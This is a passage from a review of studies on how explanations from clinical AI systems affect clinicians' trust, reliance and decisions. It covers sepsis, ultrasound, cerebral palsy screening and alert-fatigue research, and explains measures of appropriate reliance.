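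CORONET was wrong about two of the patients because it assesses only how severe the COVID-19 is, and both needed admission for reasons connected with recent chemotherapy. Fifteen of the 23 professionals wrongly discharged Daniel, whose case had no explanation, and eleven wrongly discharged Christine, whose case had one. We can learn little about the explanation's effect from this comparison, because the difference is only four people and the cases involved different patients.

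The more revealing result is that so many professionals went along with the tool when the case description gave them grounds to overrule it. A list of contributing factors shows what the tool used, so readers will notice that chemotherapy is missing only if they think of it themselves. The nurse had an easier task because Mrs Dunmore's alert named oxygen and got it wrong. If the model had left oxygen out, nothing on the screen would have prompted the nurse to mention it.

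### Differences between individuals

The effect of an explanation varies widely, even among people who do the same job. *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with nine sonographers and one obstetric doctor in the United Kingdom. The participants estimated fetal age from ultrasound images, first alone, then with a model's estimate, and then with an explanation as well. The explanation showed parts of earlier images that the model had found similar, together with heatmaps.

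The participants' average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 when they saw the model's estimate, and to 14.3 when they also saw its explanation. The second improvement could be due to chance, and some participants got worse. One participant agreed with the model on 49% of images when it gave only its estimates, and on 98% when it also gave explanations. Another's agreement fell from 97% to 69%. Two agreed with it on every image at both stages.

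Nicolson and colleagues found that age, clinical experience and prior opinions about AI did not predict who would benefit from the explanations. Changes in accuracy correlated only with whether participants said afterwards that the explanations had helped. But with ten participants, a correlation must exceed about 0.63 to be statistically significant, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect of experience. Some of the changes may also be ordinary variation, because no group repeated the task without new help.

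If this result holds up, a hospital can't use job titles to decide who should see explanations. It could let clinicians try them and then choose, but that is risky because participants in Kayser and colleagues' experiment liked the written explanations that misled them. The sonographers may have been better judges because they had just done the same task without explanations and could compare.

### Meeting a patient through the record

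None of the participants in these experiments knew the patients. Xu and colleagues did not even tell participants the patient's age or medical history. In *Towards Reducing Diagnostic Errors with Interpretable Risk Prediction*, McInerney, Flynn and colleagues (2024) chose this situation deliberately, to simulate a clinician who opens an intensive care patient's record for the first time and has only a few minutes to read it.

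Their system estimates the risk of cancer, pneumonia and pulmonary oedema, which is fluid in the lungs. A language model released in 2022 goes through the earlier notes and writes short snippets of evidence. A smaller model then gives each snippet a score for each disease, and the system combines the scores:

log-odds of the disease = baseline log-odds + average snippet score

Suppose that the baseline risk of pneumonia is 20% and that three snippets score +1.2, +0.3 and −0.6. The average is +0.3, which gives a risk of 25%. The screen also shows the risk that each snippet would imply by itself, which is 45% for the first. The snippets are faithful in that their scores produce the prediction, but they may be false because a language model wrote them.

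Four clinicians worked through 24 patients' records, using three versions of the system. They first read each record by themselves, for almost three minutes on average, and judged how likely each disease was. They then saw the predictions and at least two snippets, one at a time. They noted how useful each snippet was and whether they had already seen the information in the record. At the end, they could change their estimates.

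The clinicians rated 20 of the full system's 53 snippets (38%) useful or very useful, compared with about a quarter when the system ranked snippets by the language model's confidence or showed sentences copied from the notes. Many of the useful snippets contained information that the clinicians had missed in their own reading, so a few well-chosen lines can give a newcomer with three minutes facts that she would otherwise not have.

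Some of those facts were false. The language model wrote 108 snippets for two versions of the system, and 42 of them reworded the notes instead of copying them. A clinician checked those 42 against the notes and found five that were wholly or partly invented. One described a bleeding lesion in the colon that, according to the note, the patient no longer had. The clinicians had rated three of the five useful. All three came from the full system, so of the 20 snippets rated useful in that system, three were at least partly false. A newcomer could not tell from a snippet alone that it was false, but someone who had looked after the patient might have known that the lesion was gone.

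The clinicians changed their estimates in seven of the 58 sessions. In two of these, they raised the probability of a disease that later notes confirmed. In one of the two, the clinician had thought pulmonary oedema unlikely until reading a snippet that mentioned an abnormal heart rhythm and a risk of oedema. In the other five sessions, they changed the probability of a disease that later notes did not confirm, mostly by raising it. More suspicion might be worthwhile when a missed diagnosis is dangerous, but it also leads to more unnecessary tests.

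The study is small, and the clinicians who rated the snippets also co-wrote the paper, which may have made their ratings generous. McInerney and colleagues worry that such a system could add to clinicians' work.

### Knowing the patient

None of these experiments varied how well clinicians knew the patient while keeping their expertise the same, so their evidence about patient familiarity is indirect, and some of it is stronger than the rest.

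The snippets support the claim that a newcomer can learn useful facts from an explanation. No clinician who already knew the patient took part, so the snippets do not show whether such a clinician would learn less. She probably would, since she would already know more of the facts, and this fits what intensive care staff told Tonekaboni and colleagues about explanations that repeat what they know. But an explanation might still include something she had forgotten or something that happened while she was off duty.

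Results on expertise can't substitute for evidence on knowledge of the patient. A dermatologist who rejects a bad explanation uses knowledge that applies to any patient, whereas the nurse uses a fact about one. Fifteen years in intensive care did not help the doctor on call see that Mrs Dunmore's oxygen was not new. Being unsure is also different from not knowing the patient. The nurse knows Mrs Dunmore well but may still be unsure what a respiratory rate of 26 means, so an explanation of its importance could help her even though she charted it herself.

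Familiarity with a patient might also do harm. Xu and colleagues' physicians kept to their own diagnoses when the AI's were much better. A nurse who has seen Mrs Dunmore breathe a little fast for three days might likewise dismiss a real deterioration as normal for her. Studies of clinicians assessing patients they don't know cannot show whether knowing a patient well prevents more over-reliance errors than it causes under-reliance errors.

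An experiment could test this using the records of recently discharged patients. Researchers would pair each doctor who had treated a patient with an equally experienced doctor who had not, and show both the same alerts. Some explanations would contain a false statement about the patient's history, and others a mistake in general medicine. If familiarity works as it does in Mrs Dunmore's case, the treating doctor should catch more of the false histories, but both should catch about as many of the medical mistakes. Some alerts would also have to be right for a reason the treating doctor did not expect, to test whether she dismissed them more often than the other doctor.

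## Clinicians observed at work: explanations that contradict or repeat what they know

Some researchers have asked clinicians to think aloud while reviewing real patients' records, and one team watched staff examine infants in a clinic. Observation can show what clinicians do when an explanation conflicts with their picture of a patient or repeats something they already knew. It provides weaker evidence about whether they made the right decision, because in most of these studies nobody knew what that was.

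### A sepsis model that disagreed with doctors

*Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues, 2023) studied 24 intensive care clinicians in the eastern United States. Fifteen were senior doctors, three were doctors in specialist training and six were advanced practice providers, such as nurse practitioners. Each worked through the records of four real patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. For each patient, they decided whether to start, increase, reduce, stop or leave unchanged two treatments: intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure).

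The advice came from a version of the AI Clinician, a well-known model built from the records of past patients. It sorts patients into 750 groups with similar readings. For each group, it estimates the value of 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor, with five levels of each, and recommends the one with the highest estimate. Nobody had yet tested it prospectively on patients. Sivaraman and colleagues chose moments when the model's recommendation differed from what doctors had most often done for similar patients, but for two of the four patients it still matched what most senior doctors in the study chose without help.

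Clinicians saw their first patient with no advice, their second with a recommendation in words, and their third with a recommendation and a feature attribution chart. Their fourth came with a recommendation and a bar chart of five possible treatments. Each bar showed the model's score for a treatment, and its colour showed how often doctors had chosen that treatment.

The attribution chart showed the five readings that most influenced which group the patient was placed in, but not why that group should get one treatment rather than another. One doctor went against the advice because they could not see why low blood urea nitrogen, a result used to assess the kidneys, should favour fluids over vasopressors, and the chart did not explain it.

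Clinicians rated the advice 0.83 points more useful on a seven-point scale when it included the attribution chart than when it was in words alone, but they chose the same treatments as the model about 42% of the time with either display. When they had not seen the model's advice, they chose the same treatments 33% of the time.

Clinicians also rated a case 1.08 points more difficult with the bar chart than with no advice. The attribution chart added 0.79 points, though that difference could be due to chance. Sivaraman and colleagues think the explanations made cases seem harder by giving clinicians more to consider, especially when the evidence did not fit their picture of the patient. One senior doctor had assumed that a recommendation was based on the pressure in the large veins near the heart. The chart listed a change in blood urea nitrogen instead, and the doctor described spending "a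 little bit more mental energy" guessing where the advice came from.

This is an interpretation, since the study did not measure mental effort. The displays always came in the same order, starting with no advice and ending with the bar chart, so tiredness may have made the later cases feel harder. The clearest difference is also between no advice and advice with a chart, so some of the burden may come from the recommendation and would remain if a hospital removed the explanation. A case that feels harder is not necessarily a bad sign, because experts disagree about how to treat sepsis, and a doctor who finds the choice easy may not have thought of the alternative.

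### Ignore, negotiate, consider, rely

Sivaraman and colleagues used the recordings to sort the clinicians into four groups. Each clinician made three decisions with advice.

| Behaviour | Clinicians | What they did with the advice | Decisions it did not affect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore | 7 | Kept to their own assessment every time | 21 of 21 |
| Negotiate | 12 | Accepted some parts and rejected, changed or postponed others | 18 of 36 |
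| Consider | 3 | Followed it completely or not at all | 6 of 9 |
| Rely | 2 | Accepted at least part of it every time | 0 of 6 |

The advice had no effect on 45 of the 72 decisions, but several clinicians in the "ignore" group still became less sure of themselves when the model disagreed with them. One doctor said that a recommendation had prompted more thought about vasopressors, when normally "I would've just given the fluid bolus and not thought about it". The doctor gave the fluid anyway. As with the nurse and the ultrasound earlier, the doctor's estimate moved, but not enough to change the decision.

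The "negotiate" group found the advice more useful, rating it 4.6 out of 7, compared with 2.8 among the others. One doctor planned to restart vasopressors, saw from the bar chart that very few others had done so, and gave fluids instead. Another accepted that the patient might need a vasopressor but wanted to try fluids for a couple of hours first. A third already agreed with the general plan and was glad to take the dose from the model.

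The three clinicians in the "consider" group followed the advice when they were unsure and dismissed it when they were confident, so the advice could not correct any mistake they made with confidence.

We can't tell which group treated patients best. Ignoring the model may often have been wise. Many of its fluid doses were tiny, and one doctor compared 75 millilitres over four hours to "sprinkling water on her". Critics have found that early models of this kind sometimes recommended nonsensical treatments and too little treatment for the sickest patients. Seniority did not seem to predict how clinicians behaved, since both people in the "rely" group were senior doctors, but 24 people are too few to rule out a connection.

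Eleven of the 24 said that their next step would be to gather information at the bedside. If the model's advice on fluids differed from their own judgment, one doctor would raise the patient's legs to see how the circulation responded and look at the heart with ultrasound. On a real ward, then, much of the burden of a contradiction comes after the clinician has read it. Much of the benefit also comes then, because the examination produces facts that neither the clinician nor the model had.

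### How one piece of information changes a doctor's reasoning

*Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, by Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026), looks more closely at how this happens. It treats a display as a set of separate cues, such as a risk score or an unusual feature of the case, and examines how each affects a doctor's thinking. The researchers first joined six intensive care teams on their morning rounds. They then asked 25 doctors in specialist training to think aloud over four complicated sepsis cases, three of which came with a display. The cues came from comparing each patient with the 100 most similar patients in a large set of hospital records.

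One cue listed the features that a patient shared with those similar patients, and the researchers did not see it influence anyone. Another listed features that set the patient apart, and it changed what doctors thought about.

For Deborah, a patient in the study, the second cue flagged a history of heart-valve disease, which is a reason to be careful with fluids. But her case description said her latest heart scan showed no valve disease. Four of the five doctors who saw the cue spent extra time looking for other signs of how well her heart was working. They concluded that the old problem had resolved and that she could tolerate more fluid. None of the six doctors who saw no AI display for her gave more than a litre.

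The cue was true of Deborah's past but misleading about her present condition, and anyone who relied on it would have given her less fluid. The doctors made a useful check because the cue conflicted with something else they could see. Mrs Dunmore's oxygen line would not prompt the doctor on call to check, because nothing on his screen conflicts with it. The study did not measure how good the decisions were, so we do not know whether more fluid was better for Deborah.

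Some cues influenced doctors simply by naming an option. Every display for a patient called Richard mentioned diuretics, drugs that remove fluid from the body. Twelve of the 19 doctors who saw a display considered giving them, and nine of the twelve did. One of the six doctors who saw no display considered them. One doctor who saw a display admitted that they would not otherwise have thought of diuretics unless Richard's breathing had got worse. The nurse educator in Brisbane worried about the same effect, because colleagues fixed on sepsis once a system had suggested it.

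A clinician on one of the intensive care teams wanted AI to "short-circuit" faulty habits of thought and make people pause. The doctors in training welcomed such interruptions mainly after they had formed their own impression. When the display flagged one patient's heart rate as unusual, a doctor said this would matter only on a second pass, if the first treatment was not working. Waiting that long would spare doctors many needless interruptions, but it would also leave a wrong first diagnosis unchallenged until the patient failed to improve.

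### Senior and junior clinicians

In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026) watched how clinicians check a system's reasons. Their system, AICare, draws a curve of the patient's risk over time, lists the factors behind it and adds a summary written by a language model. It also shows how each factor relates to risk across many patients. The sixteen clinicians came from kidney and obstetric departments in China and ranged from students to chief physicians. Each assessed ten past patients, five with AICare and five from a plain summary of the record. The kidney staff judged the risk of death within a year, and the obstetricians judged the risk of premature birth.

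Usable screen recordings exist for 12 participants: nine senior clinicians with more than five years' experience and three juniors with less. The seniors inspected points on the risk curve an average of about 2.1 times, and the juniors 0.6 times. Seniors also moved more often between the patient's history and current results. They took 132 seconds per case with AICare and 114 without it, while juniors took 75 with it and 111 without. Neither difference in time was statistically significant.

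Zhu and colleagues conclude that senior clinicians look for errors in the advice, while juniors use it as a ready-made structure for their own analysis. The interviews offer some support for this. A junior doctor said he or she looked at the overall curve first to judge a patient's risk, while a chief physician said she compared the system's reasoning with her own. But the recordings include only three juniors, and cursor movements are a rough measure of thought, since a junior who leaves the cursor still may be trusting the system or reading carefully.

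AICare lowered perceived workload from 47.5 to 41.6 on a 100-point scale, while advice in the sepsis study made cases feel harder, but the comparisons were different. AICare replaced a static summary from which clinicians had to work out each trend themselves, so it saved them some work. The sepsis clinicians already had clear charts of every patient's readings, and the advice gave them one more thing to assess. Zhu and colleagues also did not select moments when the model disagreed with usual practice. An explanation may therefore reduce work by organising the record and add to it by contradicting the reader, even on the same screen.

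Doctors welcomed some contradictions. One doctor usually looked at albumin and potassium, but AICare emphasised sodium and a hormone that regulates calcium. She said this "opened up my thinking" and that she would look into the research. The system lost doctors' trust when a reason was plainly false. Another doctor noticed that the written summary cited digestive disease although the recorded value was zero, and said doctors cannot trust a conclusion that goes against clinical common sense. A doctor can check a false statement against the record in seconds, but an unfamiliar factor takes much longer to assess and may turn out to be a quirk of the model.

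Participants' confidence in their assessments rose from 3.29 to 3.71 out of five with AICare. Zhu and colleagues could compare accuracy for only eight of the kidney staff. It rose from 62.5% to 72.5%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Among the three juniors in that group, accuracy fell from 73% to 60%, though three people are too few to establish a decline. Still, growing confidence without a reliable gain in accuracy is a reason for caution. Zhu and colleagues warn that juniors may treat the display as a finished conclusion and skip their own checks, but they did not measure how often this happened.

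### Infants whom the clinicians had just examined

The participants in these studies judged patients from records. In *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?*, Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues (2026) observed clinicians who had just seen the patient, so their position was closer to that of Mrs Dunmore's nurse. The clinicians work in a Norwegian hospital team that screens infants for cerebral palsy, a movement disorder that specialists can usually diagnose with confidence only between the ages of one and two. About nine in ten infants in the programme do not have it. A model estimated each child's risk from a three-minute video of their movements. The researchers tested the model on nine infants. To protect the infants, they showed the clinicians its estimate only after the clinicians had decided what to do next.

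The estimate for the first infant was 1%, which matched the clinicians' view, and they shrugged. The estimate for the second was also 1%, but the clinicians had noticed some slightly worrying signs and decided to see the child again in three months. One of them, whom the paper calls Hanne, was troubled by how certain the machine seemed and asked whether she could see what it had detected in the video.

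The developers had expected clinicians to want an explanation of the model's inner workings, but they built something simpler, a graph of the estimated risk in each five-second stretch of the video. The graph shows a clinician where to look, and she decides whether the movement there is a worrying sign.

The clinicians were confident that the third infant had no signs of cerebral palsy, and the model gave a risk of 8%. Hanne was satisfied with this but wondered why it was not 0% or 1%. The graph showed a higher risk in the last 30 seconds, so she and a colleague watched them again. They saw a clenched fist, which can be a sign of cerebral palsy but is usually a coincidence without other signs. This small contradiction was quick to check and did not change their opinion.

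The clinicians thought the eighth infant's risk was low, but the model's estimate was 76%. "My first thought is: what did I miss?" Hanne said. She watched the video again and did a formal assessment of the child's movements, on which the infant "did not do very well". The clinicians still saw no clear signs of cerebral palsy, but they decided to watch the child more closely.

Staff who had examined a patient and reached a view changed their plan when the system disagreed. Sporsem and colleagues do not report what happened to the child, so it is unknown whether the staff were right to change it. Closer follow-up could bring earlier treatment if the infant has cerebral palsy, and that can make a lasting difference in a young brain. If the infant does not have it, the estimate has prolonged the parents' worry.

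The graph can also mislead clinicians because it marks a few seconds without showing what the model detected in them. A clinician who finds a clenched fist there may assume that the model detected it too. Sporsem and colleagues worry that clinicians will believe the system reasons as they do and give its estimates too much weight. When its estimate differs from their assessment, they may doubt what they saw before they question the model. Hanne's first thought fits that pattern, although rewatching a short video was a reasonable response to an estimate of 76%.

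### Interrupting a confident mistake

Premature closure occurs when a clinician settles on a diagnosis and stops considering others before the evidence justifies it. Clinicians have trouble noticing it in themselves because they feel they already have the answer. An explanation that contradicts their diagnosis might lead them to reconsider, which is the main argument for accepting the burden of such explanations.

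It is unclear how often this happens, because none of these studies counted the cases in which an explanation led a confident clinician to correct a wrong diagnosis. The closest example is the eighth infant, whose outcome is unknown. In the earlier experiments with CORA's cited sources and McInerney and colleagues' snippets, clinicians sometimes changed their minds for the better and sometimes for the worse. Neither experiment looked specifically at clinicians who were confident at the start, or separated the effect of the reasons from that of the answer.

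In an invented example of the figures a hospital would need, a clinician makes 100 confident diagnoses, and five are wrong. The system's explanations contradict her in four of the five wrong cases and in 19 of the 95 right ones, so about one in six of the 23 contradictions points to a mistake. If she spends five minutes checking each contradiction, she spends nearly two hours in total. If checking exposes half of the four mistakes, she corrects two diagnoses, which is almost an hour of checking for each correction.

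Whether that is worth an hour depends on how dangerous the mistake was. She also has to keep the correct diagnoses, because if doubt leads her to abandon just two of the 19, she ends up with as many wrong diagnoses as before.

If she were wrong more often, say 20 times in 100, and the rates of contradiction stayed the same, she would be contradicted 32 times, and she would be wrong in half of those cases. Contradiction is therefore most useful where confident people are often mistaken. A hospital can estimate how often they are by comparing first diagnoses with final ones, without an AI system.

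A contradiction can also draw attention to the wrong point. Mrs Dunmore's nurse can refute the line about oxygen at once. She may then feel that she has dealt with the alert and never go back to the breathing, even though she may be wrong about it.

### Alerts about patients already in treatment

Repetition is a more common complaint about the alerts that hospitals already use. Sivaraman and colleagues (2026) note that clinicians often say predictive systems add to their work by flagging patients who are irrelevant or whom they already know about.

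*Evaluation of sepsis CDS tool knowledge and utilization among graduate medical trainees* (Hijjawi and Ssentongo, 2026) reports a March 2022 survey of doctors in training at a Pennsylvania hospital. The hospital's software checked adult patients against fixed criteria for sepsis. If a patient met them, an alert appeared whenever a clinician opened the chart. The alert listed the criteria that had triggered it and linked to a second tool, the sepsis advisor, which helped clinicians order tests and treatment.

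Of the 80 trainees who knew the alert, 42 (52.5%) found both tools unhelpful. In total, 62 found the alert unhelpful, including these 42. The 67 who found only one tool or neither helpful could select more than one reason.

| Reason | Trainees (of 67) |
|---|---|
| The alert appeared for patients who did not have sepsis | 50 (74.6%) |
| It was redundant because the patient was already being treated | 46 (68.7%) |
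| It appeared too often | 45 (67.2%) |
| Opening the chart was the wrong moment for it | 34 (50.7%) |

Only 92 of 673 trainees responded to the survey, and those annoyed by the alert may have been more likely to respond. The survey also records opinions, so it does not show what share of alerts were redundant or whether any unwelcome ones helped a patient.

The software applied fixed rules and displayed the exact criteria that had triggered the alert, so its explanation was faithful. Assuming the measurements were accurate, the explanation was also correct. But a doctor would have learned nothing new from it if she had already noticed the fever and racing heart that afternoon and started antibiotics.

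The design made the repetition worse. A doctor could dismiss the alert by recording that the patient had just had surgery or that the cause was probably not an infection, but could not record that the patient was already receiving treatment. Twenty-three of the 67 asked for that option. Thirty-six of the 80 did not know how to suppress the alert, and 27 said that nurses also contacted them about alerts.

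Information about what staff have already done would help. If the software had a record that a doctor had ordered antibiotics at 22:40, it could withhold the alert or report only what had changed since then. Better wording could do little, because the alert should not have appeared in that form.

Switching off an alert also has a drawback, because an alert that is redundant for one doctor may be news to another. The day team knows that the patient has sepsis, but a doctor who takes over at night may learn it from the alert. Of the 67 trainees, 59 supported the hospital's plan to switch the alert off temporarily, which would spare the day team but leave the night doctor without it. Showing the alert once to each clinician new to the patient would suit both better, though the survey had no question about that.

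Explanations that repeat what clinicians already know can also reassure them. One doctor in the 2026 sepsis study was comforted to see that most others had made the same choice, and several wanted AI to confirm routine decisions. Reassurance may reduce a doctor's hesitation, but it is useful only if the system is less likely to agree with her when she is wrong than when she is right.

A hospital can also have nurses screen alerts before they reach physicians, as with Sepsis Watch, an early-warning system for sepsis. Clinicians were ambivalent about the system at first but came to accept it, according to Sivaraman and colleagues' 2023 paper. The paper suggests three reasons, none of which involves explanations: developers could test the system against known outcomes, it helped staff coordinate care, and doctors who distrusted it could easily ignore it.

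Screening moves the work of reading alerts to someone who has time set aside for it. On Mrs Dunmore's ward, a screening nurse could ask the bedside nurse about the oxygen before anyone called the doctor. The doctor would then hear about a patient with fast breathing and a history of home oxygen, which is a better explanation than the one on the screen. The danger is that the screening nurse might hear that the oxygen was not new and decide not to call.

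### Written reasons in hospitals

Most studies of deployed systems test the alert, not its explanation. The Pennsylvania survey asked trainees whether the alert helped them, but not whether the list of criteria did. So when staff dislike an alert, a hospital can't tell from such a study whether a better explanation would have changed their minds or whether they would have preferred the alert without one.

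The problem remains in systems that write their reasons in prose, which hospitals are beginning to use. Zhu and colleagues report that the hospitals in their study use one such system, AICare, in daily work. Its language model lists the most important indicators, describes the patient's risk and suggests what to investigate. The model is instructed to keep to the figures supplied, but it still produced the false reference to digestive disease.

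Clinicians gave the written summary 78 out of 100 for usefulness, close to the 83 they gave the risk curve. One obstetrician compared it to a quick consultation note. Another said it suited obstetrics poorly, because care depends on the week of pregnancy, and wanted a percentage risk at particular weeks. A chief physician in the kidney department called the advice "boilerplate". The clinicians gave these opinions about past cases, without having to run a ward at the same time.

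Participants also saw either all of AICare or none of it, so the study could not separate the effects of its parts. The lower workload may have come entirely from the curve, which spared them from comparing columns of old test results. The written summary may only have added reading time and an occasional false statement.

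## Trust calibration: how it is measured and what improves it

Clinicians' ratings of AICare's written summary measured only their opinions of it. A hospital also needs to know whether clinicians act on the software's advice, and whether they do so more often when the advice is right. A display can improve one of these three measures and make another worse.

Stated trust is what people report in a questionnaire or interview. Acceptance is how often they follow the advice. Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, which is harder to measure because researchers have to know whether each piece of advice was right. Suppose the doctor on call rates his trust in the ward's alerts at four out of five, and goes to see the patient after 36 of the night's 40 alerts. This gives us his stated trust and his acceptance rate of 90%, but we still don't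 know whether the four alerts he didn't act on were the false ones.

Stated trust is only a rough guide even to how often people accept an AI system's recommendations. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the correlation between people's stated reliance on the system and how often they followed its recommendations was 0.425, so stated reliance accounted for only about 18% of the variation in behaviour. People who reported relying on the system more also used its explanations more, while those who used the underlying evidence tended to report relying on the system less.

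### Two ratios for appropriate reliance

Schemmer and colleagues measure appropriate reliance with two ratios. Both require people to answer each case before they see the advice and again afterwards.

When the AI's advice is right, relative AI reliance is the share of wrong first answers that the person corrects. When the advice is wrong, relative self-reliance is the share of right first answers that she keeps.

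Suppose some doctors answer 100 cases, with these results.

| First answer | Advice | Cases | Right after advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 40 | 24 |
| Right | Wrong | 20 | 15 |
| Right | Right | 30 | 30 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | 0 |
| All cases | | 100 | 69 |

relative AI reliance = 24/40 = 60%

relative self-reliance = 15/20 = 75%

The other 40 cases count towards neither ratio, because following the advice would leave a right answer right or a wrong answer wrong.

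The doctors started with 50 right answers and finished with 69. If they had copied the advice every time, they would have had 70, with a relative AI reliance of 100% and a relative self-reliance of 0%. Judging them by only one of these ratios would then have been badly misleading.

Now suppose an explanation makes the doctors more willing to change their minds, whether the advice is right or wrong. They correct 28 of the 40 errors but keep only 13 of the 20 right answers, for a total of 71. Their accuracy has risen, but they are no better at telling right advice from wrong. Their accuracy rose because the advice was right in 40 of the 60 cases where only the advice or only the doctors were right at first. If the advice had been right in only 20 of those 60, the same change in behaviour would have left them with two fewer right answers. An explanation that helped them judge the advice might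 let them correct 28 errors and still keep 15 right answers, for a total of 73.

Real explanations often seem to change people's willingness to follow the AI more than their judgement of when it is right. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) uses both ratios. Participants whose explanations included examples corrected more of their errors than those who saw only feature attributions, but when the AI's advice was wrong, they kept fewer of their right answers than those who saw no explanation. The sizes of both effects are very uncertain, with estimates ranging from about 0% to 33% for the gain and 1% to 25% for the loss.

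*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a similar problem with explanations in ordinary language. The explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points when the system gave a single piece of advice, and by 3.8 points when it split the advice into parts. When the advice was wrong, people successfully overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The paper warns against concluding that the explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

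### Asking physicians to judge the AI

If explanations don't help people judge advice better, a system could ask them directly to assess it. Sakamoto, Harada and Shimizu (2024), in *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, tried this with 20 physicians in Japan. The study used AI Monshin, software that questions patients on a tablet in the waiting room, then gives the doctor a summary and a list of ten possible diagnoses.

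Each physician read 20 written cases based on real patients and had three minutes per case to suggest up to three diagnoses. The AI's list contained the final diagnosis in half of the cases. For each case, ten physicians also had to say whether they thought the list contained the right diagnosis. A computer randomly assigned physicians to the two groups, although Sakamoto and colleagues call the study a quasi-experiment.

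The physicians who answered the extra question were right in 41.5% of cases, compared with 46% for the others. With ten people in each group, this difference could be due to chance. The results are compatible with anything from a gain of about 4 percentage points to a loss of about 13, so they don't show that the question did harm. They do make a large benefit unlikely, including the 15-point gain that Sakamoto and colleagues had planned the study to detect.

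The physicians' judgements of the list were right 61.5% of the time, where guessing would have given 50%.

| | Diagnosis on the list | Diagnosis not on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Physician thought it was | 87 | 64 |
| Physician thought it was not | 13 | 36 |

The physicians thought the list included the correct diagnosis 151 times out of 200, but it did so only 100 times. Their approval was weak evidence that the list was right, since the diagnosis was on only 58% of the lists they approved. Their doubts were more informative, because when they thought the diagnosis was missing, it was missing 73% of the time.

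In the study, the physicians' own diagnoses were right in 54.5% of the cases in which they had judged the list correctly, and in 20.8% of the rest. Judging the AI well may lead to better diagnoses, but there are two other possible explanations for the difference.

One possible explanation is that the list itself caused the difference in accuracy. The diagnosis was on the list in 71% of the cases where physicians judged the list correctly, and in 17% of the cases where they misjudged it. A list that contains the diagnosis helps a physician find it, and also makes "yes" the correct answer to whether the list is right. Suppose that physicians were right in 73% of cases when the diagnosis was on the list and 10% when it wasn't, whatever they thought of the list. The study would still have found the same accuracy rates of 54.5% and 20.8%. Sakamoto and colleagues adjusted for how common the disease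 was and how typical its symptoms were, but not for whether the list was right.

The other explanation is that causation runs the other way, and physicians judge the AI well because they have already made the correct diagnosis. A physician who recognises appendicitis, for example, can check whether the AI's list includes it.

The randomized comparison between the groups avoids both problems, and it showed no benefit. It fairly tests the effect of the question that Sakamoto and colleagues asked physicians, but not trust calibration in general, because the physicians had no confidence score or track record on which to base an answer. They may even have become too trusting, since they afterwards estimated the AI's accuracy at 72.5%, compared with 45% in the other group, though that difference could be due to chance.

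### Explanations that clinicians trust or accept more

Many comparisons of explanation designs measure trust or acceptance but not correctness. Brown and colleagues showed 39 nurses and physicians five invented patients whom a model had classified as high risk. For each patient, the clinicians saw a feature attribution, a counterfactual and a rule, in random order. On a scale from −2 to +2, they rated their agreement that each explanation had increased their trust. Attributions averaged 0.54, counterfactuals 0.37 and rules 0.30. Attributions also scored highest for helping clinicians understand the model.

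Brown and colleagues also measured how much each type of explanation influenced clinicians. The clinicians ranked the five factors they thought most important for the patient, and could change the ranking after each explanation. They made an average of 0.81 changes after an attribution, 0.68 after a rule and 0.54 after a counterfactual. This shows that the explanations affected what clinicians thought about. But each attribution included every factor in the other two explanations, and attributions averaged 5.6 factors against 3.8 for each of the others. Clinicians may have changed their rankings more after attributions because they had more to read.

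An expert had confirmed that all five patients looked seriously ill, so trusting the model more could do no harm. We therefore can't tell whether an attribution would also make clinicians trust a false alarm. Brown and colleagues recommend that hospitals use attributions as the main explanation. Their results support this in terms of what clinicians like and understand. Of the 39 clinicians, 30 wanted only the few most important factors.

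Clinicians may accept advice more readily when the explanation is in clinical language. *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025) reports an experiment with 63 surgeons and physicians who had ordered blood products before operations. The participants made a decision about each case, saw the system's advice and decided again. They accepted the advice more when it came with a clinical explanation than when it came alone or with Shapley values from SHAP, a widely used explanation method.

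That is useful to a company whose product doctors ignore, but it does not show whether the doctors ordered blood more wisely. The researchers had recorded decisions before and after the advice. If they had also included wrong recommendations and recorded which ones were wrong, they could have calculated both of Schemmer and colleagues' ratios.

*How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust* (Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 study of 41 physicians and pharmacists who dealt with chemotherapy prescriptions. They were more inclined to accept recommendations that came with explanations, but the explanations did not help them identify the wrong ones.

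### Explanations tested on correct diagnoses

*The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians' Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy* (Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak, 2024) measured trust and correctness in the same experiment. Twenty-eight clinicians, mostly radiologists, classified breast ultrasound images as healthy, benign or malignant. They read ten images without help, then ten with each of four AI displays, which generally became more detailed. The model was 81% accurate.

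| Display | Accuracy | Average trust (0 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Suggested diagnosis only | 73.6% | 3.03 |
| With the probability of each diagnosis | 74.1% | 2.98 |
| With the tumour's location as well | 66.3% | 3.09 |
| With areas of high and low confidence marked | 66.8% | 2.89 |

Clinicians were more accurate with any of the four displays than when working alone. But accuracy was about seven points lower with either display that showed the tumour's location than with the suggestion alone, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. The display with the highest trust score had the lowest accuracy of the four, although the differences in trust were small enough to be due to chance.

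Clinicians also took longer to use the most detailed display and found it harder to understand than the bare suggestion. However, everyone saw the displays in the same order, so tiredness or harder images in the later sets could account for some of the decline.

The trust ratings may also have measured only how much clinicians agreed with the AI's suggestions. Clinicians rated both trust and agreement for every image, and the two ratings had a correlation of 0.85. Many clinicians probably reported trusting a suggestion because it matched their own diagnosis, and trust based on agreement doesn't help them when that diagnosis is wrong.

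Solomon and colleagues (2024) also measured correctness, in an experiment where physicians could compare a chest X-ray with four confirmed examples of the condition the AI suggested. They report an "overall" accuracy of 70% with these examples, but that figure covers only the images on which the AI was right. Their averages for right and wrong advice imply an accuracy over all the images of about 55% with the examples, and 52% with either a heatmap or the advice alone.

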